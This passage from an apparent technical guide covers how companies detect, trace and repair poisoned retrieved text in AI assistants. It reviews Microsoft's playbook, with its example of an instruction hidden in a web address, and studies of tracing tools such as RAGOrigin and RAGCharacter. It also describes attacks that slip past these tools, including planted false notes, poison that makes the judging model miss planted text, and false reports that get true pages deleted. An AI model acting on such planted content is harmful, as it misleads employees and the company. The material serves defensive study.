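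Some false alarms lead to a planted passage. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026), a study of a checking agent for retrieved text, describes honest questions that triggered an alarm because they retrieved a poisoned passage on a related subject. The study counts these as errors, but a reviewer would want to see that passage. The software should group alarms by passage, so that 300 questions retrieving the same suspicious passage create one case.

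The agent in *Trustworthy RAG* takes about 17 seconds per question, so it suits an overnight check better than a live one. It also missed some planted falsehoods no matter how the researchers adjusted it, because detecting them required knowledge from outside the documents. For a company's internal rules, the register of approved values can supply part of that knowledge.

### Microsoft's detection playbook

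Microsoft (2026) published a playbook in March for detecting and investigating attempts to manipulate AI assistants. It has five steps:

1. Find out which AI tools employees use, including unapproved ones, and which of them handle sensitive files.
2. Monitor prompts and unusual behaviour by the tools, and remove hidden content before it reaches a model.
3. Restrict which tools and devices can reach internal documents.
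4. When an output looks wrong, compare the assistant's activity with the web addresses and files involved, and block access if necessary.
5. Keep the list of approved tools up to date, continue monitoring and train employees to question AI outputs.

In Microsoft's example, a finance analyst receives a link to an article on a trusted news site. Someone has hidden an instruction in the part of the web address that a browser doesn't send to the site. The analyst's unapproved summarising tool copies the full address into its prompt and writes a misleadingly negative summary. The tool sends no data out and makes no unauthorised changes, so a monitor that checked only for data leaks would find nothing.

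The first step is useful because a company can't monitor an assistant it doesn't know its employees are using. But the playbook gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and it recommends Microsoft's own products at every step. It also assumes that content filters will keep hidden instructions from distorting a summary, which is optimistic because adapted attacks have often got past filters.

The playbook is also less suited to false facts than to hidden instructions. If an employee asks about refunds and the assistant reads a falsified policy page, the log shows an authorised person using an approved tool to open an ordinary document. Only the refund register, a known-answer test or a colleague who remembers the refund limit would reveal the error.

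### The cost to employees' privacy

Patil estimates that an audit record takes about 1 kilobyte of storage and 2 milliseconds per question, so logging 100,000 questions a month would need only about 100 megabytes.

The loss of privacy is much more serious. Employees may ask the assistant how to report a manager, how long sick pay lasts or how much notice they must give. A log with names and full questions would show who is ill, in dispute with the company or about to leave. Microsoft's March playbook relies on audit logs that record prompts and document access in detail, so anyone who can read those logs may learn such things.

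A company can start with metadata alone, meaning who used which service, when, and which resources the service accessed. Microsoft's guidance on investigating AI activity, published in June, begins this way (Microsoft, 2026). For poisoning, the identifiers of the retrieved passages and the index version are often enough to show that a new ticket has displaced the policy page. Metadata can still be sensitive. If an employee's questions led the assistant to open the sick-pay policy five times in a week, an administrator could guess that the employee was ill.

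The company loses some evidence if it doesn't keep employees' questions. Investigators can't see that twenty accounts sent the same prompt, or tell whether a tool call matched what the employee had asked for. One compromise is to run those comparisons automatically when the question arrives, keep the results, and delete the full text after, say, 30 days unless there is an alarm. The company could also replace names with codes and require a second person's approval before anyone links a code to an employee.

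Known-answer tests avoid most of this problem because the company writes the questions. It can keep the complete test conversations for years and use them to narrow down when an answer changed. For employees' own questions, the company should tell staff what it records, who can read the records and for how long, and check the local rules on workplace monitoring. Employees who think their manager reads every question may stop using the assistant for anything sensitive and stop reporting its mistakes.

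## How is a wrong answer traced to its source and the damage repaired?

An alarm or a complaint shows that an answer may be wrong, but not why. If an employee reports that the assistant gave the refund limit as €2,000, the figure could have come from a planted note, an outdated policy page, a saved memory, a recent change to the model or the model's own mistake. Each cause needs a different repair. Retraining the model, for example, won't remove a planted note.

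The investigator should first check the report by finding the assistant's answer in the log and confirming with the owner of the refund limit that it is wrong.

### Four tests

The investigator should first replay the original prompt with the same passages, saved memories and model version. A new search could return different passages, because the knowledge base may have changed since the employee asked. The model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the investigator should replay it several times.

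The next test is to remove the passages one at a time. The table shows invented results for the refund example, with each prompt replayed ten times.

| Passages in the prompt | Replays that gave €2,000 |
|---|---|
| All three | 6 of 10 |
| Without the planted note | 0 of 10 |
| Without the policy page | 10 of 10 |
| Without the gift card exception | 6 of 10 |

The error disappears without the note and gets worse without the policy page, which was the only passage contradicting it. The test needs repeating because a single correct answer could be chance. If the note had no effect and the model answered €2,000 in 60% of replays anyway, a single replay without the note would still avoid the error 40% of the time. Ten replays in a row would all avoid it by chance only about once in 10,000 attempts (0.4¹⁰). If removing any single passage changes nothing, two passages may support the same false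 answer, and the investigator has to remove them together.

The investigator then asks the model the question without giving it any passages or memories. If the model still answers €2,000, it may have learned the figure in training. Repeating the test with the previous version of the model shows whether the error is new.

Finally, the investigator runs the question against earlier versions of the knowledge base. With 30 daily copies, it takes at most five steps to find the day the answer changed, halving the period each time. Comparing that day's copy with the previous one shows which texts were added, edited or deleted. This is the only one of the four tests that reveals a deleted policy page, because a missing page can't appear in the saved prompt.

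| Cause | Removing passages | No passages or memories | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted note | Error disappears without the note | No €2,000 | Error begins when the note arrives |
| Outdated page | Error disappears without the page | No €2,000 | The page hasn't changed, although the real limit has |
| Saved memory | Error disappears only without the memory | No €2,000 | Error begins with a change in the memory store |
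| Changed model | Error usually remains | €2,000 from the new version only | Older documents make no difference |
| Ordinary model error | Error usually remains or comes and goes | Often €2,000 from both versions | Older documents make no difference |

A typing error would produce the same results as a planted note, so the investigator needs the provenance record to tell them apart. The sequence combines research methods with ordinary troubleshooting, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

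### Asking a model which passage is to blame

Removing passages by hand takes too long if a company receives many reports, so researchers have automated the search. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced RAGForensics, which they describe as the first such system. It takes the question and the reported wrong answer, retrieves the top K passages and uses a language model to judge whether each one caused that answer. It removes the passages that the model flags and searches again, until it has K passages that the model has checked and not flagged.

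The repeated search matters because an attacker may have planted more passages than the retriever returns in one search. If the company removes only those in the original prompt, the retriever returns the next ones and the system gives the false answer again.

Later comparisons found that the judging model is a weak point. In tests on Natural Questions, RAGForensics found at least 99% of the planted passages when the attack promoted a false answer, but missed 61% to 80% of them when the attack tried to make the assistant refuse to answer. Instructions in the planted text probably misled the judging model, as they had misled the assistant.

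### RAGOrigin's three measurements

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, is the source of those figures and replaces the judgement with measurements. Its system, RAGOrigin, first draws up a shortlist by taking the passages in order of similarity to the question, in groups of K, and having a model answer the question from each group separately. It stops when the share of groups producing the wrong answer has fallen to half. If K is 3 and only the group containing the planted note leads to €2,000, RAGOrigin stops after the second group, with six passages shortlisted.

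It then gives each passage a score:

responsibility = (similarity + relevance + influence) / 3

Similarity is the usual match between embeddings. Relevance measures how well a small language model predicts the question from the passage, and influence measures the probability that model assigns to the reported wrong answer. The software converts all three to a common scale before averaging them. The policy page would score high on similarity and relevance but low on influence, because it makes €200 more likely than €2,000. The planted note would score high on all three.

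A clustering method divides the shortlist into two groups by score, and RAGOrigin flags the group with the higher average as planted. This avoids the need to set a threshold, but RAGOrigin then flags some passages even if none was planted, and it can also miss planted ones. When the researchers limited the shortlist to the K passages that the retriever returned, RAGOrigin missed 48% of the passages from a standard PoisonedRAG attack. In many of these cases all K passages were probably planted, but the clustering still had to put some of them in the lower-scoring group.

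The results were much better with the full shortlist. The researchers tested nine attacks on five collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million passages, with five planted passages per question. RAGOrigin found nearly all the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the legitimate ones. If a shortlist contains ten legitimate passages, a 3% rate means about one wrongly flagged passage in every three reports.

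These rates apply to the shortlist, where planted text is common. On Natural Questions, a perplexity filter that flagged almost nothing classified 50% to 64% of the passages correctly, which implies that roughly 36% to 50% of them were planted. RAGOrigin's accuracy of 98% to 100% is far better, but it doesn't mean RAGOrigin could search a whole knowledge base for poison without a report to start from.

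Tracing took about two seconds per report on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, and calls to the commercial model cost no more than $0.0004. For most companies, the time people spend checking the result will cost far more.

### Vague reports and a changed knowledge base

Employees who report a wrong answer rarely copy it word for word. They may write "it told me two thousand was fine" and rephrase their question too. RAGOrigin's accuracy on Natural Questions stayed at 98% to 99% when Zhang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the wrong answers, and was 98% to 100% when they paraphrased the questions. These paraphrases kept the original meaning, but a report that says only "the refund answer is wrong" leaves out what the answer said and would be harder to use.

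The researchers also added ten relevant passages per question after the wrong answer but before the investigation, and accuracy remained at 98% to 100%. In this test, however, the planted passages were still in the knowledge base. If an insider changes the policy page to €2,000 in the morning and back to €200 in the evening, the current knowledge base no longer contains the false amount, so the investigator would need the saved prompt or an earlier version of the page.

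RAGOrigin checks for ordinary model errors in the same way as the third test above, by asking the model the same question without passages. In a test on 100 wrong answers per collection that had occurred without any attack, the check correctly identified 97% as model errors. It could mistake an attack for an ordinary error if the attacker plants a common misconception that the model would repeat even without the planted text.

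A company is more likely to face one planted note than five. *DenialRAG* (2026) studies an attack that uses a single passage of at most 100 words, and lists insiders' contributions to company knowledge bases as one realistic way to plant it. RAGOrigin's main results are only indirect evidence about such an attack, because they come from tests with five planted passages per question.

### Finding the responsible words

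An otherwise correct policy page may contain one false sentence, and removing the whole passage would also remove the correct rules around it. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, which looks for the exact words responsible. During normal use, it saves the complete prompt, the answer and the position of each passage. After someone reports a wrong answer, it replays the prompt with parts hidden to see whether the wrong answer disappears.

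The tracing method first hides the wrong answer itself in the highest-ranked passage that contains it. If that isn't enough, it tests whole passages, then sentences, then shorter phrases, and finally halves the best phrase until only a few words remain. It runs at most three rounds and screens no more than 5 passages, 5 sentences and 12 phrases in each, which keeps the number of replays small.

The tests covered five attacks and six language models. On Natural Questions, between 0.3% and 13% of the characters that RAGCharacter marked were outside the planted text, depending on the attack. On MS-MARCO, the range was 0% to 23%. Cui and Liu also adapted RAGForensics and RAGOrigin to mark words instead of passages. These versions did much worse, but neither system was designed to mark words.

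The method suits short, explicit claims such as "the limit is €2,000", because it uses the wrong answer to decide where to look. A CorruptRAG passage also claims that €200 is outdated, so hiding only "€2,000" might stop the false answer but leave a sentence that makes the assistant reject the correct one. Cui and Liu acknowledge that several phrases or passages may together cause a wrong answer. The tests also counted only answers that matched a planted claim, and GPT-5-mini gave few of these because it usually declined to answer.

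### Tracing without a report

The three systems above all start from an answer that someone has reported. TRACE, the June 2026 detector that looks for influential words shared by several passages, can run before the assistant has answered. It measures each word's influence as follows:

influence = ‖ gradient of log P(opening of an answer) ‖

The gradient measures how much a tiny change in the word's vector would change the probability that the model begins with "Yes, the answer is:". At its most sensitive setting, TRACE identified at least part of the attacker's answer for about 90% of the questions from Natural Questions and MS-MARCO and over 70% of those from HotpotQA.

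TRACE is also fast, taking 1 to 9 seconds per question in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, compared with 5 to 17 seconds for their reconstruction of RAGForensics. It detected at least as many attacks, although they had set TRACE to its most sensitive level. At the balanced setting, about 40% of its false alarms pointed to the correct answer.

| Method | What it needs | Planted text found | Honest text or questions wrongly flagged |
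|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics, false-answer attacks | Reported answer and a judging model | 99–100% of passages | 4–5% of honest passages |
| RAGForensics, refusal attacks | The same | 20–39% of passages | 0–2% of honest passages |
| RAGOrigin, all nine attacks | Reported answer and a small open model | Nearly 100% of passages | 0–3% of honest passages |
| RAGCharacter | Reported answer and the saved prompt | Exact words, with errors of 0.3–13% in what it marks | See the previous column |
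| TRACE, balanced setting | Access to the model's internals | 88% of attacks | 13% of clean questions |

The first four rows show results on Natural Questions, and the last row is an average over three collections. The rows for RAGForensics and RAGOrigin come from the same tests and can be compared directly, but the other two measure different things.

### A false report as an attack

An attacker can also use the tracing software to remove a true document. Suppose the planted note is in the knowledge base, but the assistant still answers €200 because it relies on the policy page. The attacker reports €200 as wrong. RAGOrigin then looks for the text that makes €200 likely and correctly identifies the policy page as the source. If the software automatically deletes the text it identifies, the policy page is removed and nothing is left to contradict the note.

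All three report-based methods are exposed to this attack because they trace an answer to its source without checking whether the answer is true. RAGForensics treats the reported error as confirmation that the retriever returned poisoned text. Cui and Liu assume that users report honestly and exclude adversarial feedback from their study. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption, but note that false reports could get honest documents removed and recommend that a person verify the result. None of these studies measured how often such an attack would succeed, and no later study appears to have either.

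Honest employees can cause the same damage by mistake. Someone who remembers last year's limit may report the new one as an error. The owner's confirmation at the start of the investigation protects against both problems if the owner checks the actual rule and doesn't just trust the report. The company can also let the software quarantine unapproved notes and tickets by itself, but require the owner's consent before it acts on an approved page.

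### Repairing the damage

Once the owner has confirmed that €2,000 is wrong, the company should block automatic refunds and quarantine the note without waiting for all the tests. Quarantining the note means removing it from the search index but keeping a copy, which the investigator needs for the replays.

| Repair step | In the refund example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine the text | Take the planted note out of the index | Tested: after removal of the traced passages, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time |
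| Find copies and derived text | Look for stored answers, summaries and solved cases based on the note | Experiments show that false memories spread; the clean-up is ordinary practice |
| Clear caches and memories | Delete temporary copies and any memory of a €2,000 limit | A real product used deleted text for a time; clearing is ordinary practice |
| Restore an earlier version | Bring back the approved policy page if someone edited it | Ordinary practice |
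| Retrain from clean ratings | Only if the company tuned a model on false ratings | Ordinary practice, with no direct test in the studies discussed here |
| Rerun the tests | Ask about the limit in several wordings and from several accounts | Ordinary practice |
| Tell the people affected | Contact everyone who received €2,000 | Ordinary practice |

The first row's result comes from RAGOrigin's tests, in which the same attacks succeeded 69% to 100% of the time before the removal. Removing only the responsible words has weaker support. Cui and Liu tested it on saved prompts and leave open whether it still works after a new search or if the software splits the documents differently.

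Text derived from the note is easy to miss. Besides the solved case based on the €1,500 refund, the assistant may have stored its own €2,000 answer, and a monthly summary may list the refund as normal. Comparing hashes finds only exact copies of the note. To find derived text, the software needs a record of which passages each stored answer used, so that it can trace everything based on the note. Without that record, the investigator has to search by meaning for texts about refund limits that appeared after the note.

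Restoring the whole knowledge base would remove many of these texts at once, but it would also remove a lot of legitimate work. If the note arrived 18 days ago and 500 documents change every week, a full restoration would undo about 1,300 changes. Restoring only the affected pages is usually better. A full restoration makes sense if the attacker had administrator access and nobody knows what else has changed.

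If the company tuned a model on false ratings, it has to retrain from a version saved before the attack, leaving out the suspect ratings. Since a small model is quick to retrain, the main difficulty is deciding which ratings to leave out. A company that has overwritten the earlier version may have to start again from the provider's original model.

The known-answer tests should run only after the caches are empty, because otherwise the assistant may return old answers. Passing the tests shows that the assistant now gives the right limit, but employees who asked last week may still be acting on the wrong one.

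In the earlier example, 54 of 100 employees received the false limit. If the log records which passages each prompt contained, the company can find those 54 and tell them what was wrong, what the correct limit is and which refunds to check. The finance department should separately review all refunds above €200 that went out without a signature, since some employees may have passed the false limit on to colleagues who never used the assistant. If the company has deleted the log to protect employees' privacy, it has to notify everyone who could have asked about the limit.
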